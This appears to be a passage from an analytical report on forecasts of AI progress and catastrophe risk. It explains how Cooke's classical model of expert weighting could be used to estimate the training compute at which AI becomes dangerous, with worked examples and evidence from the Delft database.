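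LEAP's panellists also underestimated AI at first. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, although a reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems.

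Mathematics was a bigger surprise. In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares this with a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for such a result was about 2054. Todd, who is on the LEAP panel and includes his own mistakes, finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most over 18 months, and experts somewhat less. The heads of AI companies, who have the most obvious reason to exaggerate, were only slightly too optimistic.

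Superforecasters have since revised their views more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers wave 8 of the survey, from April and May 2026. That wave repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20.

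On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. They expect that by 2028 a model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, while the experts expect this by 2030. Both groups give an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Here that means a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk job better than a highly skilled professional, at no more than five times the cost. If most panellists do come to agree, the superforecasters' median date for that is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. Both dates are still much later than the ones AI companies talk about.

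Wave 9, in May and June 2026, was about harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's median was 35%. Most forecasters had in mind cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

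Superforecasters gave the higher number this time, unlike in 2022, but that doesn't show that the old gap has closed. The newer question concerned fifty deaths, while the XPT's participants disagreed about the deaths of hundreds of millions. Forecasters can give 70% to the smaller event and 1% to the larger without contradicting themselves. The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for mass death, so it is unclear whether superforecasters still see less risk there.

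The experts answered that question separately for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A few months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported the experts' median forecasts without specifying a scenario, alongside the median forecast of four AI models. All figures below are for an AI catastrophe that kills at least about a tenth of humanity.

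| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The LEAP experts' 5% for 2100 is less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT, although AI has advanced faster than nearly everyone predicted. The estimates probably differ because the institute asked different people. LEAP's experts include economists, policy researchers and people from industry, whereas the XPT had about 30 AI experts. Experts may also have become less concerned, but the only way to tell would be to ask the same people again.

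The AI models' forecasts are close to those of the XPT's experts, who gave 0.35%, 5% and 12% for the same years. The match is not independent confirmation, because the XPT has been public since 2023 and the models search the web before they answer, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The models' four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

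AI models have a good general forecasting record. In July 2026 one matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin too small to be statistically significant. But those questions were resolved soon after they were asked, and in the XPT, accuracy on such questions did not predict a person's views on extinction. There is no obvious reason to expect AI models to be different.

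### Why a catastrophe forecast doesn't give a compute level

After so many forecasts of catastrophe, it is tempting to try to work out from them how much compute is dangerous. It can't be done, because each forecast combines two judgements. For a danger that requires AI to have a certain capability,

P(catastrophe) = P(level passed) × P(catastrophe, given that the level is passed),

where all three probabilities are for the same period, and somebody "passes the level" by training a model with at least the danger-onset compute for that year's methods. Only the first factor has anything to do with FLOP. It also depends on how large training runs become, so even a forecaster who stated it separately wouldn't have given an estimate of danger-onset compute.

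Three imaginary forecasters show how much gets lost. They all expect the largest training run before 2035 to use 10^29 FLOP. Each gives a normal distribution on a log scale for danger-onset compute, assuming 2035 methods, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude.

| | Median danger-onset compute | Chance that the level is passed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Chance of catastrophe |
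|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10^27 | 98% | 5% | 4.9% |
| Ben | 10^27 | 98% | 0.625% | 0.6% |
| Carla | 10^30 | 16% | 31% | 4.9% |

Ana and Ben agree on how much training compute makes AI dangerous, but Ana's probability of catastrophe is eight times Ben's, the same ratio as between the experts' and superforecasters' probabilities of AI extinction in the XPT. Ana and Carla give the same probability of catastrophe, although Carla thinks danger begins at a thousand times as much compute. A government that saw only the probabilities of catastrophe in the last column would think that Ana and Carla agreed and that Ben was the outlier. To decide where to set a compute limit, it should group Ana with Ben.

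The sceptics and concerned participants in the 2023 study look more like Ana and Ben than like Ana and Carla, at least if the dangerous capability is doing nearly all mental work better than people. Dividing each group's probability of existential catastrophe by its probability of such AI gives about 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12% divided by 90%) and 23% for the concerned (20% divided by 88%). Almost all of the disagreement is therefore about how likely catastrophe is if such AI is developed. The calculation is rough, because a ratio of medians generally differs from the median of individual ratios, and because several sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to cause such a catastrophe. If they are right, the dangerous level of capability is higher, and part of the disagreement is about whether AI will reach it.

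The second factor also includes what the forecaster expects governments to do. Some of LEAP's panellists thought smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A forecaster may think catastrophe unlikely because they expect a strict limit on training. It would be circular for a government to cite that forecast as a reason not to set that limit.

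Forecasters can separate the factors if the question requires it. LEAP's rapid scenario comes close to isolating the second factor. If AI matches the best humans at nearly everything by 2030, someone has presumably passed the dangerous level under most definitions of danger, so the experts' 10% by 2100 is roughly the chance they give to catastrophe after that level is passed. This is probably the survey's most useful number for deciding whether a limit is worth having, but it doesn't help decide where to set one, because the scenario describes what AI can do and not how much compute went into it.

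For biological weapons, the second factor needs to be split again, because the harm depends on both the model and the safeguards in place. The institute's July 2025 working paper, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, covers both. Such a study could estimate the effect of safeguards, which a question about a model without them leaves out.

A tournament could also ask forecasters for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if nobody trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP before then. Asking the same question for 10^25, 10^27 and 10^28 would show how much extra risk each forecaster sees in a looser limit, which is close to what a government needs to know. The question would have to state why nobody trains larger models. Otherwise, one forecaster might imagine an effective treaty while another imagines a war that destroyed the chip factories.

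Nobody knows how good the answers would be. At most one of the four limits could be the real one, so the organisers could never score the forecasts for the others. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions like these first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, which already match the best humans on ordinary questions.

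## Cooke's classical model: weighting experts by test questions

A forecasting tournament can take years to show which participants are accurate. In Cooke's classical model, the organisers test experts within a single study by asking them seed questions from their own field along with the target questions, which are the ones the study is meant to answer. The better an expert does on the seed questions, the more weight the organisers give to that expert's target answers.

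Everyone involved agrees on the method before seeing the result, which Cooke calls "rational consensus". The experts don't have to agree on an answer, as they do in SHELF. According to *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008), anyone who then rejects the result has to show that the method violated some scientific requirement that nobody had mentioned. This could be useful in treaty negotiations, where each side might otherwise wait to see the number before judging the method.

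### The calibration score

Each expert gives a 5%, 50% and 95% point for every question. These three points divide the possible answers into four intervals, and for a well-calibrated expert the truth falls in them with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The organisers count how many of the N seed answers fell in each interval and divide by N to get the actual shares, s = (s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4). They then calculate how far the actual shares are from the expected ones, a quantity called relative information:

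I(s, p) = s_1 ln(s_1/p_1) + s_2 ln(s_2/p_2) + s_3 ln(s_3/p_3) + s_4 ln(s_4/p_4).

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. If the expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how large such mismatches get by chance. The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the expert's value. That is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck, so a higher score is better.

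Suppose an expert, Dora, answers ten seed questions, and the truth falls in her four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. Then I(s, p) = 0.2 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, and a chi-square variable exceeds that 83% of the time, so her score is 0.83. No expert can score higher with ten questions, because a perfect score would require the truth to fall below the 5% point on exactly half a question.

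Emil's counts are 4, 1, 1 and 4, so eight of the ten answers fell outside his 90% ranges. His I(s, p) is 1.36. Multiplying that by 20 gives 27.3, which corresponds to a score of 0.000005.

The score ignores how close an expert's best estimates are to the truth. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an expert whose median is exactly right on nine questions out of ten. By convention, an answer equal to the median counts as falling in the second interval, so the counts across the four intervals could be 1, 9, 0 and 0. The expert would then score about 0.003, which most analysts would consider poor. This case is very unlikely, but it shows that the score measures how well experts describe their uncertainty rather than how much they know.

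### The information score

An expert can be well calibrated and still be little help if their ranges are enormous. The information score therefore measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat background. For each question, the organisers find the smallest range that includes every expert's answers and the truth, if they know it, and usually extend it by 10% at each end. If r_1 to r_4 are the shares of this range that an expert's four intervals cover, the expert's information on that question is

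0.05 ln(0.05/r_1) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r_2) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r_3) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r_4).

The information score is the average over the seed questions.

For training compute, the organisers should measure the shares in powers of ten. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) recommends this logarithmic background when answers span more than four powers of ten. On an ordinary scale, a range from 10^21 to 10^23 FLOP is a million times narrower than one from 10^27 to 10^29, although both span a factor of 100. Experts who gave low answers would therefore seem far better informed than experts who gave high ones, and would get more weight.

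Suppose the background range is 12 powers of ten wide on every seed question, with each expert's median in the middle. Dora's 5% and 95% points are three powers of ten either side of her median. These three points divide the background range into quarters, which gives her an information score of 0.37. Emil's 5% and 95% points are only 0.3 powers of ten either side of his median, so his score is 2.38. His ranges are a tenth as wide as Dora's in powers of ten, but his score is only about six times higher.

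### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The table adds a third expert, Fay, and shows the weights before any cut-off.

| | Answers in each interval | Calibration | 90% range spans a factor of | Information | Calibration × information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
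| Dora | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1,000,000 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Fay | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 49% |
| Emil | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 4 | 2.38 | 0.00001 | 0.002% |

Fay's narrower ranges make up for her lower calibration, but Emil would need about 160,000 times Dora's information score to match her weight. Calibration scores often differ by several powers of ten within a panel and information scores rarely do, so information scores mainly affect the relative weights of experts who are about equally well calibrated.

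The organisers choose the cut-off by trying each expert's calibration score in turn. Here the options are to keep everyone, drop Emil, or keep only Dora. For each option, they form the weighted linear pool, read off its 5%, 50% and 95% points on the seed questions, and score it as if it were another expert. They keep the option whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information. In a common variant, item weights, an expert's weight also varies by question and is higher where the expert gives a narrower range.

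Suppose the target question asks how much training compute makes AI dangerous. Dora's three points are 10^24, 10^27 and 10^30 FLOP, Fay's are 10^26.5, 10^28 and 10^29.5, and Emil's are 10^28.7, 10^29 and 10^29.3. The chance that danger begins below 10^26 FLOP is 35% according to Dora, 4% according to Fay and 2% according to Emil. The pooled chance is 14% with equal weights and 20% with the weights in the table. If the best cut-off had left only Dora, it would be 35%.

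### Does the score reward honesty?

With enough seed questions, experts maximise their expected weight by stating what they believe. Suppose an expert reports a 5% point but privately thinks there is a 20% chance that the truth is below it. They should expect their calibration score to fall towards zero as the number of questions grows. Once it is below the cut-off, they get no weight, however narrow their ranges. The proof requires a cut-off but doesn't determine its value, so the organisers can pick the one that works best. It also assumes many more than ten questions.

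Scoring each answer separately, as forecasting tournaments do, also rewards honesty. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, argue that rewarding honesty isn't the same as rewarding quality. In their example, two forecasters each predict rain for 1,000 days, using ten probabilities from 5% to 95% on 100 days each. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second is badly calibrated, because it rains on 1% of the days given a probability below 50% and on 99% of the days given one above 50%. The second forecaster still gets about half the Brier penalty of the first.

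That result makes sense if the aim is to identify who can tell wet days from dry ones. But a government setting a compute limit has to take the experts' probabilities at face value, and anyone who did that with the second forecaster's 45% would be badly misled.

### The Delft database

Cooke worked at Delft University of Technology, which has collected data from studies that used his method. When Cooke and Goossens reviewed these data, they covered 45 panels with 521 experts, on subjects including nuclear accidents, volcanoes, food poisoning and options trading. Organisations with real decisions to make had commissioned all the studies.

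Most experts in these studies were badly calibrated. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, examined 49 later studies and found that only 133 of 516 experts passed the usual statistical test, a calibration score of at least 0.05. Averaging the experts' judgments with equal weights corrects much of this. In the original 45 panels, the equal-weight average scored 0.05 or less only seven times.

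Performance weights did better still. Judged by calibration times information, the performance-weighted pool beat both the equal-weight pool and the best single expert in 27 of the 45 panels. In another 15, the best cut-off gave one expert all the weight, so the performance-weighted pool was the same as the best expert. Equal weights came first in one panel, and the best expert beat both pools in the remaining two. In one of those two, on how radioactive material moves through soil, every expert was very badly calibrated, and weighting could not fix that, so every pool was very badly calibrated too. The only explanations Cooke and Goossens found were bad luck and the panel's having only four experts.

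These results overstate how well performance weights work, because the organisers had chosen the weights and the cut-off to do well on the same seed questions. Cooke and Goossens also point out that no theorem guarantees that performance weights will beat equal weights, so the case for performance weights depends on how well they do on other questions.

### Tests on questions held back

The target questions would make the best test, but their answers rarely become known. Researchers instead use cross-validation, in which they hold back some of the seed questions, set the weights using the rest, and compare the two pools on the held-back questions.

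The early attempts gave conflicting results. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) review several that held back one question at a time. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies in 2008, but no significant difference across 40 studies a year later.

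Cooke replies that holding back one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. Weighting the experts by how well they predicted all the tosses gives them equal weight, so the pool gives heads a 50% chance. If a researcher holds back one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pool gives that tail only a 32% chance. If the researcher holds back a head instead, the pool gives that head a 32% chance. Over ten tosses, this lowers the probability that the pool gives to the actual results by a factor of nearly 90.

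Although the example is contrived, the bias it shows is real. Leaving out a question that an expert got wrong raises that expert's weight in the pooled answer to that same question.

Colson and Cooke held back 20% of the seed questions in each of 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They averaged the results over every possible choice of held-back questions, of which there are 45 when two are held back from ten. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this favourable to performance weights would be about 0.1%. Typically, the performance-weighted pool's product of calibration and information was 1.44 times that of the equal-weight pool. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, performance weights did worse however many questions the researchers held back. When Cooke and colleagues extended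 the test to 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42.

Cooke has co-written much of the research that favours his method, including both of these tests. However, other researchers can use the data. Eggstaff and colleagues, working without Cooke, tested 62 studies and also found that performance weights did significantly better.

A more serious reservation is that performance weighting beat equal weighting on information but not on calibration. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on the held-back questions was 0.54 for the equal-weight pool and 0.43 for the performance-weighted pool. The performance-weighted pool still scored higher overall because its distributions were more concentrated. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, its information score was about twice the equal-weight pool's. The overall score is the product of the two scores, so doubling information raises it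 as much as doubling calibration.

The evidence shows that performance weights usually produce sharper distributions with slightly worse calibration. Whether that is an improvement depends on the decision. A government considering a ban on large training runs might not want that trade, because it could allow a dangerous model if the pool's 5% point is too high, whereas if the pool's range is too wide, it mostly learns that the experts know little.

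### Better best estimates

The classical model seems to produce accurate medians even though it doesn't reward them. Cooke and colleagues compared three estimates with a baseline, the equal-weight average of the experts' medians. The performance-weighted average of the medians was 43% closer to the truth than the baseline, the median of the performance-weighted pool was 58% closer, and the median of the equal-weight pool was 29% closer.

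These percentages make the gains sound larger than they are. "58% closer" means that the baseline's typical error was 1.58 times as large, so the error fell by 37%. Pooling the distributions with equal weights, which needs no seed questions, cut the error by 22%. Adding performance weights cut the remaining error by about 18%.

Cooke and colleagues also appear to have measured the errors on the same questions they used to set the weights. Eggstaff and colleagues' results are reassuring here, since they tested on held-back questions and the median of the performance-weighted pool was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions are far from independent, because they come from splitting the same 62 studies in many ways.

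A panel on training compute might gain less from pooling experts' distributions instead of averaging their medians. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two equally uncertain experts whose medians are 1 and 9, each with a distribution that is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The average of the medians is 5, but the median of the pooled distribution is 3, the midpoint on that scale. Organisers who already average the exponents of the estimates, as powers of ten, would get 3 with either method.

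The choice between averaging experts' quantiles and averaging their distributions matters more for whole distributions, because an average of quantiles doesn't reflect how far apart the experts' estimates are. In nine of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, equal-weight averages of quantiles had a calibration score below 0.001, so organisers who decide against performance weights should still average the distributions.

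### How much of a weight is luck

With so few seed questions, one answer can change the weights a lot. Two answers fell below Fay's 5% points. If one of them had been slightly higher, just above her 5% point for that question, her calibration score would have been 0.83 instead of 0.31, and her share of the weight 72% instead of 49%. Even with every expert's forecasts about AI unchanged, their combined probability that danger begins below 10^26 FLOP would then have been 13% instead of 20%.

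In real studies, a single seed question can noticeably change the results. In a Dutch study of office rents with 16 seed questions, Cooke and Goossens dropped each question in turn. For eight of them, the pooled distribution changed about as much as one expert's distribution differs from another's. Among the 58 participants whom Hemming and colleagues asked about the Great Barrier Reef, the best calibration score was 0.53. That participant would have scored 0.93 if one fewer answer had fallen outside their ranges.

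The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation with ten questions, so Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into the difference between two calibration scores that are both well above 0.05. But the weights are proportional to those scores, so such differences can still greatly affect how much weight each expert gets. More questions would help, and Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, while Cooke originally suggested eight to ten. Finding 15 good ones may be difficult, especially for a subject like danger-onset compute.

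Critics also object when one expert gets all the weight, as happened in a third of the original Delft panels. Which expert gets it can depend partly on luck. When Cooke and colleagues weighted an ice sheet panel using different subsets of its seed questions, each of seven experts got no weight with some subsets and all of it with others. Hanea and Nane reply that "weight zero does not mean value zero", because experts with no weight still help to set the background range and often know much the same things as the experts with weight.

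This is little reassurance if the expert given no weight is the one who disagrees. In the example of nine experts, equal weights gave an 11% chance that danger begins below 10^26 FLOP because one of the nine was nearly certain of it. With performance weights, that chance could be close to 0% or 100%, depending on who did best on a handful of other questions. The organisers should also publish the equal-weight result and every expert's scores and distributions, so that a government can see when its decision depends on the weights.

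### Whether some experts really are better

Weighting experts by their scores would be pointless if the scores differed only by luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this in 49 studies by shuffling the answers to each seed question among the members of a panel, so that each imaginary expert had answers from different people. They repeated this 1,000 times per study. If no expert were consistently better than the others, the real experts' average calibration should beat 95% of the shuffled panels in only two or three studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are therefore consistently better at judging their own uncertainty, at least across the seed questions of one study. It is harder to establish whether they are also better on the target questions, because the answers to those are usually unknown.

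Better-calibrated experts also tend to give more accurate medians, but the relationship is weak. Nane and Cooke found a rank correlation of −0.25 between calibration scores and percentage errors.

The choice of test affects who counts as well calibrated. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) applied five measures of calibration to 530 experts. Only 27% passed Cooke's chi-square test, while 62% passed another test that is more lenient towards overconfidence. Four of the five measures still favoured performance weights over equal weights on calibration, but Rongen and colleagues set and tested the weights on the same questions. The exception was a measure that can't detect whether an expert's answers are consistently too high or too low. That would be a bad measure for a compute limit, because a panel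 whose answers were consistently too high would lead a government to allow dangerous training.

For the panel on ice sheets, Nane and Cooke found that where the truth fell within an expert's distribution depended much more on the question than on the expert. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. On one question, for example, the truth was above the median of 19 of the 20 experts. Weighting can favour the experts who make fewer mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake that nearly all of them make.

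## Setting weights when the question has never been resolved

Cooke's method weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, then applies those weights to their answers to a target question. If the target is the amount of training compute at which AI becomes dangerous, the seed questions differ greatly from it, because they can only be about models that somebody has built or soon will. The weights are useful only if the experts who do well on the seed questions would also do well on the target.

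### What performance weights assume

Performance weights improve a panel's estimate if four things are true:

1. Differences between experts' seed scores reflect skill more than luck.
2. The seeds are independent enough to count as separate tests.
3. The skill that the seeds measure carries over to the target question.
4. The experts make different mistakes on the target, so that some answers are better than others.

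There is decent evidence that some experts are more skilled than others, since Cooke and colleagues found lasting differences in 20 of 49 panels. But small differences are very hard to measure. Williams and colleagues cite a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements, about a hundred times as many as a test with 15 seeds provides. For the same reason, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov, 2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance across many questions. A short test can still identify an expert like Emil, whose 90% ranges missed eight answers out of ten, but it can't reliably tell Dora from Fay.

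Cooke's formula assumes that the seed questions are independent, which is a bigger problem than it looks. Suppose ten seed questions are about how much compute it took to reach ten different test scores in 2026, and a new training method has just greatly reduced the compute needed for all ten. An expert who hadn't heard of the method may give ranges that are too high on every question. The formula counts this as ten failures, though the expert was wrong about only one thing. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering related seed questions, and found that a test that should have rejected 5% of them rejected up to 68%.

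Adding more seeds of the same kind doesn't help much. Calleo shows that if the correlation between every pair of seeds is at least ρ, any number of them carries less information than 3.684/ρ independent seeds. That limit is about 15 seeds when ρ = 0.25 and about 7 when ρ = 0.5. In three published social science studies, 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

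The simplest correction divides each expert's mismatch, 2N × I(s, p), by that ratio before converting it to a calibration score. With a ratio of 1.6, Dora's score rises from 0.83 to 0.91 and Fay's from 0.31 to 0.53. Fay's share of the weight rises from 49% to 60%, and the panel's pooled chance that danger begins below 10^26 FLOP falls from 20% to 16%. Calleo tried ratios between 1.25 and 2 on 45 real studies, and more than 5% of the weight moved in 29% to 44% of the studies.

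Organisers who want relevant seed questions will tend to choose ones that are related to each other. Questions about AI training depend on the same few facts about chips, data and methods, so a panel on compute probably has fewer independent seed questions than it appears to.

### Whether the skill carries over

Nobody has shown that skill on seed questions carries over to a question like this one, which has never been resolved. The best evidence comes from tests on held-back seeds, but those seeds came from the same lists as the rest, so the tests show only that an expert who judges some office rents well will judge others well. In the XPT, accuracy on short-run questions did not indicate whose views on long-run risk to trust.

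Some of the skill probably carries over. A person who habitually gives ranges that are too narrow is likely to do so again on an unfamiliar question. Seed questions can therefore give a fair idea of whose ranges to distrust, but a much poorer idea of whose medians are about right.

Experts are divided over where the median for danger-onset compute lies. One camp thinks present methods are nearly enough for dangerous AI, and the other thinks dangerous AI needs a breakthrough. Both can be equally good at estimating how much compute went into existing models, since both can read the same papers. If seed scores are unrelated to which camp is right, performance weighting will shift influence between the camps more or less at random. In a panel of nine with three people in the first camp, a cut-off that left only one expert would give that camp all the weight a third of the time and none otherwise.

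Nor can any weights correct a mistake that all the experts share, such as an error in a published estimate they all rely on.

### Seeds for danger-onset compute

A good seed question is hard but not hopeless. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) calls this the "Goldilocks zone". In its example of forecasts 25 years ahead, nobody could be expected to name the American president, but an expert might do better than chance on national borders or the spread of nuclear weapons. For a panel on compute, the organisers also need to learn the answer in time to set the weights, and the experts must not already know it. Four kinds of seed questions come to mind.

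| Family of seeds | Can the organisers get the answer? | Do experts already know it? | How close is it to danger-onset compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of released open-weight models | Usually | Often, or they can calculate it | Far, because no capability is involved |
| Smallest model to reach a past benchmark score | Only an upper bound, unless they run an experiment | Roughly | Close in form, but at a much smaller scale |
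| Scores of unreleased models with known compute | Only with the developer's help | Only the developer's staff | Close in scale, but for capabilities that already exist |
| Dates when training runs pass set levels | Often late, and usually as an outside estimate | No | Far, because it depends on money and chips |

**Open-weight models.** Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, and its developer often publishes enough detail to calculate the training compute. The usual rule is six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters on each of 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An expert who knows the rule can work this out in a minute, so seed questions about open-weight models should cover models that haven't come out yet. Even then, they mainly test knowledge of what developers spend.

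Total training compute can also be a poor guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 took less than 10% as much compute as the pre-training of GPT-4o, but produced far more improvement per FLOP. An expert could be excellent at estimating compute totals and still have no idea how capable the resulting models would be.

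**Past benchmark scores.** Asking for the smallest model to reach a given score is closest to the target question, since both concern the least compute that is enough for a capability. Records of released models give only an upper bound. At a small scale, however, the organisers could find the true minimum for a fixed training recipe by training ten models at each of five budgets from 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. This would take about ten days on sixteen H100 chips, which perform 10^22 FLOP in a week. Nobody could look up the answer beforehand. The weakness is that the target amount of compute may be a million times larger or more.

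**Unreleased models.** A developer could give the facilitator a model's compute and test scores in confidence, and the experts would estimate one from the other. This would test their judgement near frontier scale, though the developer's staff would have to skip those questions. The organisers should use raw test results rather than a composite index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on its capabilities index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so it may be unclear whether the true score is above or below an expert's 95th percentile. These seed questions are also likely to be related. The best score on that index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, and anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have guessed too low on every question.

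RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. When the question opened, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known model, Grok 4, had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. RAND will resolve the question using the developer's own statement if there is one, and otherwise Epoch AI's estimate, however speculative. Experts who answer such a question are therefore partly predicting what Epoch AI will estimate. RAND will void the question if someone turns out to have passed 10^27 FLOP before it opened.

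Milestones can also resolve too late for a panel that needs to report next spring. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) stopped accepting forecasts in March 2025 but isn't scheduled to resolve until the end of 2030.

For a panel that meets in January 2027, the seeds might include the following. Each asks for a 5%, 50% and 95% point.

1. Among open-weight models released in February and March 2027 with enough published detail to calculate their training compute, what will the largest figure be?
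2. What is the smallest training compute of any model released by the end of 2026 that scores at least 80% on MMLU, leaving out distilled models?
3. By what factor did that minimum fall between the end of 2023 and the end of 2026?
4. The organisers will train small models with the attached recipe. At what budget will half of them score at least 60% on the attached reading test?
5. A developer has told the facilitator how much compute it took to train a certain model. The model's test scores are attached. How much was it?
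6. Another unreleased model took the amount of compute stated on the attached sheet. How many of 100 unpublished programming problems does it solve?
7. The developer then trained the same model with ten times as much reinforcement learning. How many does it solve now?
8. On what date will Epoch AI first list a model trained with at least 10^27 FLOP?

Questions 4 and 5 are the best of these, because question 4 asks for a true minimum and question 5 goes from capability to compute at a realistic scale. Question 8 is the worst, since its answer may not be known until after the panel has reported. Questions 2 and 3 depend on the same record, and questions 6 and 7 on the same model, so the eight provide less information than eight independent seeds would. A real panel would need at least twice as many. None of the eight involves a capability that no model has yet, which is the hardest part of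 the target question.

Organisers can also test experts without knowing any answers, by looking for contradictions. In a survey of XPT participants described in Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the median AI expert gave a 15% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 5% chance that it would do so before 2100. Any year before 2070 is also before 2100, so some of these experts must have contradicted themselves. For a panel on compute, organisers could compare each expert's direct answer with the one implied by their views on algorithmic efficiency and today's models. The facilitator should send contradictions back to the expert to fix, since a careless answer isn't evidence about which camp is right.

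### When equal weights are safer

Equal weights need no seed questions, so no expert can gain influence through lucky answers to them. They are the safer choice when there are few independent seeds, when the seeds are unlike the target, or when the experts disagree about something the seeds don't test. A panel on danger-onset compute meets all three conditions. The low tail also matters most here, and equal weights were slightly better calibrated than performance weights on held-back seeds.

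Using equal weights instead of performance weights probably loses only a little accuracy. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), performance weights cut the error of the equal-weight pool's median by about 12%. The 2019 draft implied a cut of about 18%. These gains are on questions like the seed questions, so the gain in estimating how much training compute makes AI dangerous could easily be zero.

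A new finding also favors averaging whole distributions instead of best estimates. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that experts' single-number forecasts are sometimes so far off that averaging more of them may not bring the result closer to a stable value. This is a real danger when one expert says 10^25 and another says 10^35.

Weighting experts by reputation would be worse than either. Experts with more citations or higher status don't forecast better, according to *Science forecasting special sauce*, Cooke's article in Resources about the 2020 paper.

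Performance weights make more sense when engineers in the two-stage design estimate how much compute a model needs to reach a level on a test slightly above today's. Seeds from the second and third families are nearly the same kind of question, so skill should carry over. The organisers could use performance weights for those levels and go back to equal weights for levels far beyond any existing model.

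Equal weights also have a flaw, because the choice of panellists determines how much weight each view gets. If three of nine panellists think that danger is near, their view gets a third of the weight. It would have got two thirds if the organisers had invited three more people who held that view and three fewer who didn't. Organisers who choose equal weights should explain how they chose the panellists.

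### Rewarding experts for predicting each other

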